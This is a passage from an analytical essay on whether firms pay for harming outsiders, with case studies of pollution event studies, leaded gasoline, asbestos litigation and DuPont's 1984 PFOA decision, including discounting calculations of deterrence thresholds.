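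A more awkward problem is that share prices may already include an expected penalty. Suppose investors think there is a 40% chance that a factory will have to pay $100 million for polluting a river. The share price already reflects $40 million of that, so when the penalty becomes certain, the firm's value falls by only $60 million. A researcher who subtracts the full $100 million from that fall gets a reputational loss of minus $40 million. If losing customers had also reduced the firm's value by $40 million, the calculation would show no reputational loss.

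This may well have happened in the pollution study. In the cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the firm's value, but the shares fell by only 0.62%. Investors had either expected much of the penalty already or underestimated it when the news broke. In both cases, subtracting the full penalty can hide a reputational loss, so a statistically insignificant result is weaker evidence of no loss than it may seem.

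The British study mostly avoids this problem, since few investors knew about a case before the announcement. But it has only 14 cases of harm to outsiders, too few for a precise estimate. A rough calculation from its published statistics suggests that those cases are still consistent with a true reputational loss of 1.5%. The offenses were also mild. Seven of the 14 were failures to report trades correctly, which are unlikely to have made anyone close an account. Part of the difference between the two groups also comes from firm size, because the firms that harmed customers or investors included some very small companies, whose shares tend to react more. When Armour and colleagues allowed for size, industry, the penalty and the 2007 financial crisis, the gap shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 but remained statistically significant.

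They also added back nearly all the cases against listed companies that they had left out. With 80 cases, the average fall for harm to customers and investors was only 1.32%, and harm to outsiders still produced a tiny rise. So the choice of cases changes the size of the effect a good deal, but not its direction.

The two bodies of evidence have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion. The pollution study covers hundreds of cases, some of them grave, such as a storage tank that burst and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. Its cases came from the *Wall Street Journal*, so it probably leans toward violations that customers could easily have heard about. If reputational losses from pollution were large, they should have shown up in this sample. They are probably small rather than exactly zero.

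### Firms that nobody catches

All these studies count only firms that were caught. This matters less for comparing the two kinds of harm than for judging whether the losses deter firms. For a firm deciding whether to cheat, the expected loss is 38% multiplied by the chance of being caught, as in the formula for deterrent value.

Nobody knows well how likely a firm is to be caught. Karpoff and colleagues give a rough estimate for false accounts, based on the number of enforcement actions being about 40% of the number of firms that corrected their published accounts. But a firm that successfully hides its fraud never corrects its accounts, so the true chance could be much lower. In an average year, the authorities took action over false accounts against about 0.32% of listed US firms. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, cited by VoxEU, estimate that a company has about a 15% chance of engaging in fraud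 in any given year. Dividing the first figure by the second would put the chance of being caught at around 2%, but this is crude because the figures cover different kinds of fraud and different years.

Deterrence depends heavily on the chance of being caught. A firm caught with false books loses about 29% of its value, before correcting for inflated accounts. If the chance of being caught is 40%, the expected loss is almost 12%, which ought to deter most boards. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is only about 0.6%.

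Fraud can therefore be common even when the reputational loss is large. This fraud is against investors, who employ analysts and auditors to look for problems. People who live near a chemical plant rarely have anyone checking for them, unless a government agency does.

Serious cases are also more likely to be studied. Haslem, Hutton and Smith looked at a large sample of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses than most earlier work. Armour and colleagues think this may be because many of those suits concerned less serious conduct. If so, the large numbers in the table apply to the worst cases rather than ordinary ones.

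### Whether investors have started to care

Much of the pollution evidence is old. The 2005 study's data end in 2000, before social media and most large investors' attention to environmental records. Flammer (2013) argues that shareholders' attitudes may have changed a great deal since then. Exxon's shares fell only from $44.50 on the day of its 1989 oil spill in Alaska to $41.75 in April, and had recovered by June. BP's shares fell much further after its 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Flammer accepts that the two companies differ and that BP's spill was worse, but doubts that this explains such a large gap.

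However, the comparison does not show that BP lost more reputation. A worse spill also brings bigger cleanup bills and damages, and the fall in the share price includes those. Estimating the reputational loss requires subtracting these costs from the fall in the firm's value. Brady and colleagues did this for more recent violations and found no significant reputational loss.

Their result does not fully rule out a slower reputational loss. In *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the thesis that preceded the replication, Brady (2018) suggests that share prices now fall less on the news because investors follow environmental records more closely and are less surprised. If so, a poor environmental record may keep a firm's share price lower all the time, and an event study would miss most of that loss. But prices would also fall less if penalties had shrunk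 relative to firm value, and the replication found that they had. The data do not settle which explanation is right.

Research on analysts' forecasts gives stronger evidence that firms lose customers when they behave badly. François Derrien and co-authors found that analysts cut their forecasts of a firm's earnings after bad news about its environmental or social conduct, mainly because they expected lower sales rather than higher costs. But such news covers unsafe products and mistreated employees as well as polluted rivers. Meier and colleagues' work on US shoppers had the same problem, and when they separated the ratings, they found no significant link between sales and a firm's environmental record. Until someone splits the forecasts in the same way, we can't tell from them whether firms lose customers by harming outsiders.

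A firm can also lose some sales and suffer a reputational loss too small for event studies to detect. By Christensen and colleagues' figures, the brand with $2 billion in annual sales would lose about $9 million in sales after a highly visible revelation. If a third of that would have been profit and the company is worth $2 billion, the loss is $3 million, or 0.15% of its value. A company's shares can easily move ten times as much on a day with no news.

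## Leaded gasoline: a harm spread over the whole population

Leaded gasoline went on sale in the United States in February 1923. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in July 2021. The harm began early, but it led to almost none of the other steps by which customers punish a seller.

### A cure for engine knock

An engine knocks when its fuel ignites too early, which wastes power and damages the engine (Sutton, *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*). Drivers could hear the knocking. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley's group at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of gasoline would stop it. This cost about a penny a gallon, according to *ETHYL*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the additive. Midgley calculated that GM could win a fifth of the gasoline market and make 3 cents a gallon, or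 about $36 million a year. GM and the chemical company DuPont joined Standard Oil of New Jersey to sell the additive through a new company, the Ethyl Corporation.

Drivers noticed the smoother engine at once, but not the lead leaving through the tailpipe. The companies had less excuse, because in 1922 the US Public Health Service asked whether the fuel might be a "serious menace to public health". Midgley replied that GM had considered the question very seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken".

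The first known victims were the workers who made the additive. In October 1924, men at Standard's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to have violent spasms and snatch at imaginary insects. At least five died. Newspapers around the world put the story on their front pages, and within weeks New Jersey had closed the plant and banned sales of leaded gasoline. New York City and Philadelphia also banned sales. Seven men had already died at other plants over the previous year, but nobody outside the partnership had connected those deaths.

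Workers are counterparties, and these workers fell ill quickly and together, in a building where their employer knew what they were breathing. Kovarik writes that the companies then made their refineries safer but overlooked the danger to the public. Even in the workers' case, though, the plant closed because state officials shut it, rather than because employees quit.

### Kehoe's rule

In May 1925, the U.S. Public Health Service held a one-day conference in Washington on whether leaded gasoline was safe for the public. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, urged the companies to find something other than lead to stop engine knock. Frank Howard of Standard Oil answered that a possible hazard did not justify giving up such a gift.

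Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, became the main defender of this position. He held that critics must show that a product is dangerous before anyone restricts it. The rule has some merit, because almost anything might hurt someone. A 1924 *New York Times* editorial pointed out that nobody proposed to stop building airplanes because flying was risky. But the rule protects the public only if the danger is investigated by someone who would not lose money by finding it.

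After the conference, a committee of six medical experts reviewed a study of garage and filling station workers. Some had damaged red blood cells, but none had obvious lead poisoning. One member estimated how much lead the public would breathe, relying on a test from Ethyl's own laboratory that suggested 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. (When independent researchers measured street air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than he had estimated.) In January 1926, the committee reported that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that, if use became widespread, "conditions may arise very different from those studied by us", and asked for the research to continue.

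Kehoe did most of the research that followed, and the lead industry paid for it. His subjects ate or breathed measured amounts of lead, sometimes for years, while he looked for the level at which a doctor could detect illness. He settled on 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood (µg/dL) for adults and 60 for children. Because he found some lead in everybody, he concluded that it was natural and that the body could cope with it.

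The funding could influence Kehoe's research through his choice of question, even if he faked nothing. He studied the lead level at which people became visibly ill, and the public's levels were well below it. Asking whether children were learning more slowly would have been more awkward for his employer. When the physician Randolph Byers reported in 1943 that 20 children with lead poisoning had behavior problems, industry officials offered him research money. He refused it, and they threatened to sue.

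### What Patterson and Needleman measured

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, came across the problem by accident while trying to work out the age of the earth from the rate at which uranium decays into lead. His samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water and his own hair. Once he had learned to keep it out, he realized that earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for the natural level. In 1965, he reported that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Later work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment supported him, finding far less lead in layers from before the industrial revolution than in recent ones.

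Everybody was breathing lead, so there was no unexposed group to show what a normal level was. This undid Kehoe's argument that lead in the body was normal because everybody had it. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* estimates that people before industry had 0.016 µg/dL of lead in their blood. American children under six averaged about a thousand times as much in the mid-1970s, 16.5 µg/dL, and were still healthy by Kehoe's standard.

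Patterson had shown that the exposure was unnatural. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, studied what it did to people by collecting teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren, because teeth record past exposure better than blood does. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after he allowed for differences such as family background. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the first convincing evidence that fairly low exposures reduce IQ came in 1979, 56 years after leaded gasoline went on sale.

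Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job because of his findings. Needleman's findings led to a federal misconduct inquiry in 1991, which vindicated his methods. Kovarik traces the inquiry to a law firm that represented Ethyl.

### Drivers who kept buying lead

According to *The Automobile and American Life* (2016), drivers in the eastern and southern United States could buy a lead-free premium gasoline from Amoco from 1915 to 1970. But buying it did almost nothing to protect them from other drivers' exhaust, and about 90% of American gasoline contained lead from 1930 to 1976.

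Around 1970, when pollution was much in the news, most of the major refiners introduced a lead-free fuel, but it sold badly. Time reported the following year that lead-free and low-lead fuels together made up little more than 3% of gasoline sales.

Price was one reason drivers kept buying leaded gasoline. A 1970 newspaper report, *CLEANER AIR Unleaded petrol in America*, said Chevron's planned unleaded fuel would cost about 3 cents a gallon more than leaded regular. It also had a lower octane rating, so it did not suit every engine. Yet *Saving Maintenance Dollars with Lead-Free Gasoline* (Gray and Azhari, 1972) found that drivers who used lead-free fuel saved 4 to 5 cents a gallon on spark plugs, exhaust systems and carburetors. If that is right, many drivers would have saved money overall by switching. But they saw the higher price every time they filled up, while the savings on repairs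 came years later, so customers did not punish leaded gasoline even for the harm it did to their own cars.

### Catalytic converters and the courts

The first serious setback for leaded gasoline came from a law about other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. GM responded with the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust as it passes over platinum. Lead ruins the platinum, so GM, which had introduced leaded gasoline, now needed unleaded fuel. Time's *FUEL* (1974) reported that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered all larger gas stations, about half the national total, to offer unleaded from July 1974.

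The EPA also ordered refiners in 1973 to reduce the lead in their gasoline step by step. Ethyl sued, and in 1974 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court threw out the rule. The full court restored it in 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act was meant to be precautionary and that the agency did not have to prove actual harm before regulating. That standard was nearly the reverse of Kehoe's rule, and the court adopted it before the 1979 evidence on IQ.

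Some drivers kept buying leaded gasoline, which was cheaper, even when it damaged their own cars. In a car with the newest type of converter, it raised emissions of unburned fuel sixfold. In 1983 the EPA found that about 15.5% of vehicles that needed unleaded were running on leaded, up from 13.5% a year earlier, so customer pressure was, if anything, working against the switch to unleaded.

### The 1985 cost-benefit analysis

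The EPA's economists then asked whether it was worth removing nearly all the lead that remained. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, studied a cut from 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.10. They ran a computer model of the refining industry under each limit and took the difference in cost. For 1986, in 1983 dollars, they estimated:

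| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and extra schooling | 0.60 |
| Fewer heart attacks, strokes and early deaths among men | 5.90 |
| Less of other pollutants | 0.22 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance costs | 0.91 |
| Better fuel economy | 0.19 |
| **Total benefits** | **7.82** |
| Extra refining costs | 0.61 |
| **Net benefits** | **7.21** |

The largest figure is also the least certain, because it depended on new studies linking lead to high blood pressure. The EPA decided not to rely on those studies until other scientists had examined them. Without that figure, the net benefit falls to about $1.3 billion, but the benefits are still more than three times the costs.

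The children's figure is probably too low. Schwartz and colleagues expected the rule to keep blood lead below 25 µg/dL in about 172,000 children in 1986, and counted savings of $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra teaching for each child. They put no value on preventing lasting damage to a child's intelligence, or on any benefit to children who were already below 25.

Vehicle owners alone would save $1.1 billion, well over the whole cost of the rule. They had not already saved this money by buying unleaded, partly because stations charged a premium for it that was three to four times the extra cost of refining it. The new limit would make leaded regular more expensive to produce than unleaded, so Schwartz and colleagues expected most drivers who were wrongly using leaded to stop.

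The limit fell to 0.50 grams in July 1985 and to 0.10 in January 1986, and Congress's ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996. By then, average blood lead had dropped to 3.6 µg/dL. Other sources of lead, such as the solder in food cans, were shrinking too, but blood lead had risen with gasoline sales every summer and fallen with them every winter, and Schwartz and colleagues attributed about half the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s to gasoline. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* describes a similar fall later in Shanghai, where the share of children with blood lead above 10 µg/dL dropped from 57.8% to 25.7% in the year after the city began its phase-out.

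So regulation worked at a modest cost once independent scientists had measured the harm and refiners had another way to raise octane. The wait for an alternative to lead is harder to excuse than the wait for evidence of harm. Kovarik shows that GM and Standard were privately discussing alcohol and benzene blends while telling the public that no alternative existed. These blends did stop knocking, though Schwartz and colleagues found that, even in 1985, the alternatives to lead cost refiners more.

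### How much damage it did

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that lead had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, at 5.9 points on average. Nobody can tell that a person who scores 97 would have scored 103 without lead exposure, so hardly any victims know that lead harmed them.

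McFarland and colleagues used national surveys that had measured lead in young children's blood since 1976. For 1940 to 1975, before the surveys began, they estimated blood lead from how much leaded gasoline the country used. They then converted blood lead into lost IQ using results from *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, which pooled studies from several countries and found no safe threshold.

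The IQ total is much less certain than it looks. The worst-affected people were born before the surveys began, so their blood lead levels had to be predicted. McFarland and colleagues give margins of error for the number of people exposed, but not for the IQ total.

The total also includes harm from lead in paint and pipes, although later work sometimes attributes all of it to gasoline, as *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* does. Halving the total to match gasoline's share of blood lead in the 1970s would somewhat overstate gasoline's effect. The first few micrograms do the most damage, so removing half of a child's lead would have prevented less than half of the loss. Even a loss of 200 million points would be enormous.

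### Whether the makers paid

The makers of tetraethyl lead do not appear to have paid the public for this harm. Kovarik's history covers them over more than 80 years and mentions no such payment, though it could have missed a private settlement.

In 1999, children from four families filed suit in Baltimore against 21 companies, including makers of tetraethyl lead and of lead paint, according to the court's opinion in *Kennedy v. Lasting Paints*. A judge dismissed counts against DuPont, Ethyl and PPG, another chemical company, as PCI Magazine reported in *Judge Dismisses Claims in Lead Paint Lawsuit*. Parts of the case were still before Maryland's highest court in 2008. It is hard for a child with lead in her blood to show how much of it came from gasoline, and even harder to show which company's gasoline it came from.

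Even a large court payment decades later might not have changed the decision in 1923. Suppose the companies had known for certain that a court would make them pay $1 billion in 50 years. At an interest rate of 10%, that would have been the same as paying about $8.5 million in 1923, which is less than three months of the income Midgley was forecasting. At 3%, it would have been the same as paying about $228 million, or a little over six years of that income.

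## Asbestos and PFOA: harms that appear decades later

Leaded gasoline harmed outsiders slowly, so either the slowness of the harm or the fact that its victims were outsiders could explain why its makers lost so little business. Asbestos helps separate these explanations because many of its victims were counterparties, employed by companies that made or bought asbestos products. They could in principle have quit or held out for higher pay, as people do in jobs with dangers they can see.

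### Workers who could have left

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that American workplaces used widely until the early 1970s. Breathing the fibers can cause asbestosis (a scarring of the lungs), lung cancer or mesothelioma (a fatal cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen). These diseases usually take decades to appear. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) reports that most of the early legal claims came from workers in asbestos mining and manufacturing. Later claims came increasingly from places such as paper mills and food plants, where asbestos was present but few people handled it routinely.

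One group of counterparties, insurers, did respond to the harm. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* reports that in 1918 doctors published X-ray findings on 15 people exposed to asbestos, and that American and Canadian insurers soon began refusing to insure asbestos workers because covering them cost too much. Insurers have records on many policyholders, so they can see a pattern that no single worker could. But their refusal hurt the workers, who went without insurance, and did not reduce the makers' sales.

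The danger was never a complete secret. A Massachusetts foreman filed the first official US compensation claim for asbestos disease in 1927, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* ran an editorial on asbestosis the next year. But few insulators read medical journals. Clarence Borel, who began installing insulation in 1936, later testified that he and his workmates knew the dust was bad but told one another that it dissolved when it reached the lungs. Workers who believed this had no reason to ask for higher pay in return for the risk.

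### What the makers kept to themselves

Later lawsuits made the companies' internal papers public. Charles Fletcher describes many of them in *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, a podcast for a law firm that has an interest in the story because it represents mesothelioma patients. In 1933 Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos maker, settled with 11 workers for a total of $30,000, on condition that their lawyer never bring another asbestos case. In 1935 Johns-Manville's lawyer, Vandiver Brown, and the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, another maker, agreed in letters that asbestosis should get as little publicity as possible.

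Fletcher's *The Saranac Coverup* recounts that in 1936 Brown organized funding for research at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, under a contract that let the companies control publication. By 1943 the laboratory's director had found tumors in 82% of a group of mice exposed to asbestos. He died in 1946 before publishing, and in January 1947 the companies agreed to delete the references to cancer and tumors. In 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor recommended not telling workers whose X-rays showed early asbestosis, so that each could "live and work in peace".

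Independent scientists were slower to find the cancer risk. The epidemiologist Richard Doll described how they found it in a 1975 lecture, *Pott and the prospects for prevention*. In 1935, two doctors reported lung cancer in a man who had died with severe asbestosis, but hardly anyone paid attention. A 1949 report found lung cancer in 13.2% of autopsies on people with asbestosis, compared with 1.3% for silicosis, another dust disease. Doll settled the matter in 1955 by finding that heavily exposed factory workers had died of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate.

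Lilienfeld (1991) concludes in *The silence* that the industry and many of its insurers suppressed what they had learned about cancer, and that this exposed millions of workers and killed hundreds of thousands. The suppression seems well established, but it may not account for all of those deaths. If the companies had published the mouse results in 1943, and if people had believed them, warnings might have come about a decade before Doll's proof. Those warnings could have saved many lives, but they would have come too late for people who had been breathing the dust since the 1920s. Even an honest industry would have learned about the cancers long after it began causing them.

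In the 1960s, Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, studied insulation workers using their union's records, which no manufacturer controlled, and found far more cancer than normal. In 1964, almost thirty years after Brown's letters, he led a conference at the New York Academy of Sciences that, according to *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany*, changed the course of the debate.

### What the makers eventually paid

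Borel sued the makers of the insulation and died before the trial, but his suit succeeded. In 1973, a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard*. It held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know, and must warn the people who use its products. Gelman (2026) writes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the case opened the modern era of asbestos lawsuits. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982.

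By the end of 2002, about 730,000 Americans had filed asbestos claims, and companies and their insurers had spent more than $70 billion on them. These figures are estimates because the country has no register of claimants, as RAND researchers noted. Carroll and colleagues found that claimants received 42 cents of each dollar spent, or about $40,000 per person. Another 31 cents went to the defendants' legal costs, and 27 cents went to the claimants' own lawyers and related costs. By mid-2004, at least 73 companies with large numbers of claims had filed for bankruptcy.

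People who fall ill from asbestos today often have to claim from a trust left by a bankrupt company. More than 60 such trusts exist, according to Daylongs' *Asbestos Trust Fund Claims in 2026*. Johns-Manville's trust, set up in 1988, has paid over $5 billion to more than a million people, according to the law firm Motley Rice, or roughly $5,000 each. In 2025 it paid 5.1% of the value it assigned to each claim, according to Drugwatch. The Celotex Asbestos Trust, left by a maker of building products, was paying 7% as of June 2023. A few trusts pay much more, up to 60%.

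These huge sums bankrupted the largest asbestos maker in 1982. But in 1935, a bankruptcy 47 years away was a mild threat to the people running the company, because hardly any of them could have expected to still be running it by then. A distant court payment would have been a similarly mild threat to the makers of leaded gasoline.

Later managers may not have learned much from the payments either. As the original makers went bankrupt, lawyers turned to companies that had never made asbestos, and at least 8,400 defendants had faced claims by 2002. Carroll and colleagues point out that managers have no reason to change their conduct if they think it has little to do with such lawsuits.

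### The American ban

The EPA tried to ban asbestos in 1989, and a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, threw out the ban in 1991. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, one type of asbestos, with phase-outs lasting from months to years. It began to reconsider the rule in 2025 but dropped the reconsideration that July.

Chemical companies' trade associations then argued in court that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and several health groups argued that it did not go far enough. A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on November 19, 2026. In *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) explained for the panel that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them. The ban therefore stands, but the panel did not decide whether it was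 lawful. Another panel of the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule earlier in 2026. The asbestos ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

The firefighters in the case cited government data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the general rate, but the court regarded their claim of increased risk as conjecture. Courts look for an actual injury, and asbestos injuries appear decades after exposure.

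### DuPont's meeting in May 1984

We can only guess how asbestos makers weighed a distant lawsuit against present profit, but the chemical company DuPont left much better evidence of its reasoning. From 1951 it used PFOA, also known as C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the air, the ground and the Ohio River, and most of the people who drank it were outsiders.

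*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2017) uses lawsuit documents to reconstruct what DuPont's executives knew and what their choices were worth. By the early 1960s, the company's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981, 3M, which supplied the chemical, told DuPont that rats exposed in the womb had developed eye defects. DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers away from the chemical but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbors.

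In 1984, DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from the area, and some samples contained PFOA. That May, executives met at headquarters in Delaware to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They chose to carry on as before, and DuPont more than doubled production.

A memo from the meeting includes safe exposure levels for employees and an assurance that their actual exposure was below those levels. It includes no such limit for the community. This shows the difference in how DuPont treated counterparties and outsiders, although it may have treated its workers better partly because it was already testing their blood.

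The executives expected the legal and medical departments to favor giving up PFOA altogether, and they wrote that the decision came down to the company's image and liability. The memo also records a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales reply in the 2026 revision of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* that the memo left out key details about the chemical. They don't claim that anyone set out to poison the neighbors, but the documents show that executives repeatedly chose to keep using PFOA and not to find out more about it.

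### Why polluting could pay

According to the memo, the incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales discount the running costs at 5.6%, which is the 1984 interest rate on short-term government debt (9.8%) minus expected inflation (4.2%). That brings the total to $18.8 million in 1984 dollars.

For the other side of the comparison, they assume that DuPont foresaw exactly what it would later pay. They discount those payments at the full 9.8%, because the payments are already in the dollars of the year when DuPont made them. The last column below follows from their figures:

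| Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| State fine, 1997 | $0.2 million | under $0.1 million |
| Settlement over drinking water, 2005 | $107 million | $15 million |
| Health study and medical monitoring, 2005 | $350 million | $49 million |
| EPA settlement for withholding information, 2005 | $16.5 million | $2.3 million |
| Settlement of about 3,500 lawsuits, 2017 | $670 million | $31 million |
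| **Total** | **$1,144 million** | **$97 million** |

Shapira and Zingales round the total from $97 million to $100 million. They sometimes describe this as the 1984 value of $1 billion paid in 2017, but $1 billion paid entirely in 2017 would have been worth only about $46 million in 1984. The total is higher because DuPont paid a good part of the money in 2005.

On these figures, continuing production was more profitable than stopping. PFOA would bring in profits worth about $1.1 billion in 1984 money, so DuPont would have ended up about $1 billion ahead even if it had been certain to pay the full $100 million.

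Whether to buy the incinerator depended on the chance of getting caught. In the terms of the earlier inequality about skipping a safety measure, *S* is $18.8 million and the discounted penalty is $100 million, so polluting pays if

*p* < 18.8/100 ≈ 19%.

If the executives thought they had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty was $10 million, and skipping the incinerator saved shareholders almost $9 million.

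DuPont's decision was very bad for everyone else. Shapira and Zingales put the harm to health at $369 million in 1984 money, a deliberately conservative estimate. It covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts, and leaves out suffering and all environmental damage. DuPont passed up an $18.8 million measure that could have prevented most of the harm, and the penalties it eventually paid were worth only about a quarter of the estimated harm.

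(In a 2017 trial, DuPont argued that it had rejected incineration because burning PFOA might release another toxic chemical. Its own documents gave cost as a reason, and included designs to prevent such a release.)

The calculation also shows how much of the deterrent was lost to delay alone. Here are the same payments, moved to earlier dates:

| When DuPont pays | Value in 1984 | Polluting pays if the chance of being caught is below |
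|---|---|---|
| Immediately, in 1984 | $1,144 million | 1.6% |
| 20 years sooner than it did | about $650 million | 2.9% |
| 10 years sooner than it did | $255 million | 7.4% |
| When it did | $100 million | 19% |

(For the 20-year case, Shapira and Zingales print $746 million and 2.5%, but their own interest rate gives the figures in the table.)

Some of that delay came from the chemical and some from the courts. DuPont settled the first lawsuit in 2001. If it had paid the whole $1,144 million that year, the penalty would have been worth about $233 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of being caught was below 8%. Faster courts could therefore have more than halved that threshold, even if nobody had discovered the harm sooner.

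### How the firm controlled the information

Economists usually expect lawsuits, regulation and reputation to back one another up. If a regulator is too close to the industry, victims can sue, and if the courts are slow, customers may leave at once. Shapira and Zingales argue that all three failed together in the PFOA case because each depended on information that DuPont held.

Victims can't sue over a harm unless they know what happened. DuPont's neighbors had never heard of PFOA, and a diagnosis of cancer or thyroid disease doesn't show what caused it. The Tennants, a farming family, were the first to sue, after their cattle drank from a creek near a DuPont landfill and died. Local regulators told the family that they weren't looking after the animals properly.

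DuPont made the evidence harder to find. One of its lawyers held workshops for employees on what not to write down about PFOA. The company numbered the copies of a 1994 memo on the chemical's effects and had recipients return them for shredding. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". If damages depend on what a company knew, the company has some reason to avoid finding out, and larger penalties strengthen that reason.

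Regulators depended on the same source. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, let companies keep using older chemicals such as PFOA unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. In practice, most of that evidence had to come from the companies. DuPont had set its own limit for drinking water at 1 part per billion. After it found more than that near the plant, a team it had appointed jointly with the state regulator raised the limit to 150. The state official who signed the first agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting company DuPont had hired to carry it out. The EPA called its $16.5 million settlement with DuPont in 2005 its largest ever, but adjusted for inflation, that was about an eighth of what the incinerator would have cost in 1984.

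Concern for its reputation did not restrain DuPont either, partly because few people nearby wanted to spread the news. DuPont was the biggest employer in the area and a major local advertiser, and local journalists did not want the story. Members of the Tennants' church shunned them. National newspapers became interested only in the early 2000s, after the lawsuits had produced documents they could quote. Around that time, a public relations firm proposed that DuPont hire leading scientists, partly so that they could not testify for the other side.

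Even if the harm from PFOA had been fully publicized, customers might not have punished the company much. Most people who bought Teflon pans did not drink the contaminated well water in West Virginia, and the share-price studies found that polluters lose little reputation.

The executives had even less to fear than the company. By 2003, when the press began covering PFOA, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched that coverage for the names of the executives involved and found only that of the former chief medical officer, whose department the business side had overruled.

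The asbestos makers had used some of the same methods, including controlling what researchers published and reaching settlements that bound a lawyer to silence. The sick workers' employers kept the X-rays, and DuPont had the water samples. In both cases, outsiders learned the most once a court forced the company to hand over its files.

### How much depends on the odds

The 19% threshold is only as good as the case that DuPont's executives thought their chance of being caught was lower, and nobody recorded what they thought. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been low, because DuPont paid as much as it did only after four unlikely events:

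- The Tennants found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies, through a family connection.
- DuPont's lawyers wrote frank emails, before they understood that opponents could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring without proving that they were ill.
- Bilott's team spent settlement money on paying residents $400 each to take part in a health study, which gave scientists the data to link PFOA to six diseases.

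If each event had a 50% chance, and they were independent, the chance of all four was about 6%.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The four events were not fully independent, since Bilott's skill played a part in more than one. More importantly, 6% is the chance of DuPont being caught in that particular way, and a whistleblower or a curious scientist might have exposed it instead. With four separate routes, each with a 6% chance, the chance of DuPont being caught would be about 23%, which is above the threshold, though some routes might have led to smaller payments.

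Evidence from other companies is more persuasive. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks late, and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. So companies had reported at most about a fifth of these risks on time, and a report to the EPA is far from enough to make a company pay a billion dollars in damages. This evidence, the emails and the lucky timing in West Virginia together make a figure below 19% quite believable for 1984, but I would not call it proven.

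The threshold also depends on the interest rate. Shapira and Zingales use a short-term rate for payments decades away, although they note that the ten-year rate on the day of the meeting was 13.5%. At that rate, the present value of both the penalties and the incinerator's running costs falls, and the threshold rises to about 27%. At rates closer to those of recent decades, say 5% with 2% inflation, the threshold falls to about 11%. The $18.8 million is the cost of an incinerator that runs forever. If it had run only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, it would have cost about $15 million, and the threshold would be closer to 16%.

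Discounting limits how much payments after 2017 change the result. DuPont and its successors could face large cleanup bills, especially since a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's listing of the two most common "forever chemicals" as hazardous under the Superfund cleanup law, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules* reports. But at a 9.8% annual discount rate, another $1 billion paid in 2027 would add only about $18 million to the 1984 total.

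This evidence concerns one decision at one firm. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was rich, respected and known for its safety research, so most theories would predict that it would behave well. That makes it a good test of whether such pollution can be profitable, but it doesn't show how often it is. A company that bought the incinerator in 1984 would have left no lawsuit or archive to study.

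In one respect, though, DuPont's case understates the problem, because its safety measure was so cheap. If the incinerator had cost five times as much, or about $94 million, society would still have been better off with it, because the harm was at least $369 million. But DuPont's shareholders would have gained from it only if the company had been almost certain to be caught.

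## Social media: harms to users who do not leave

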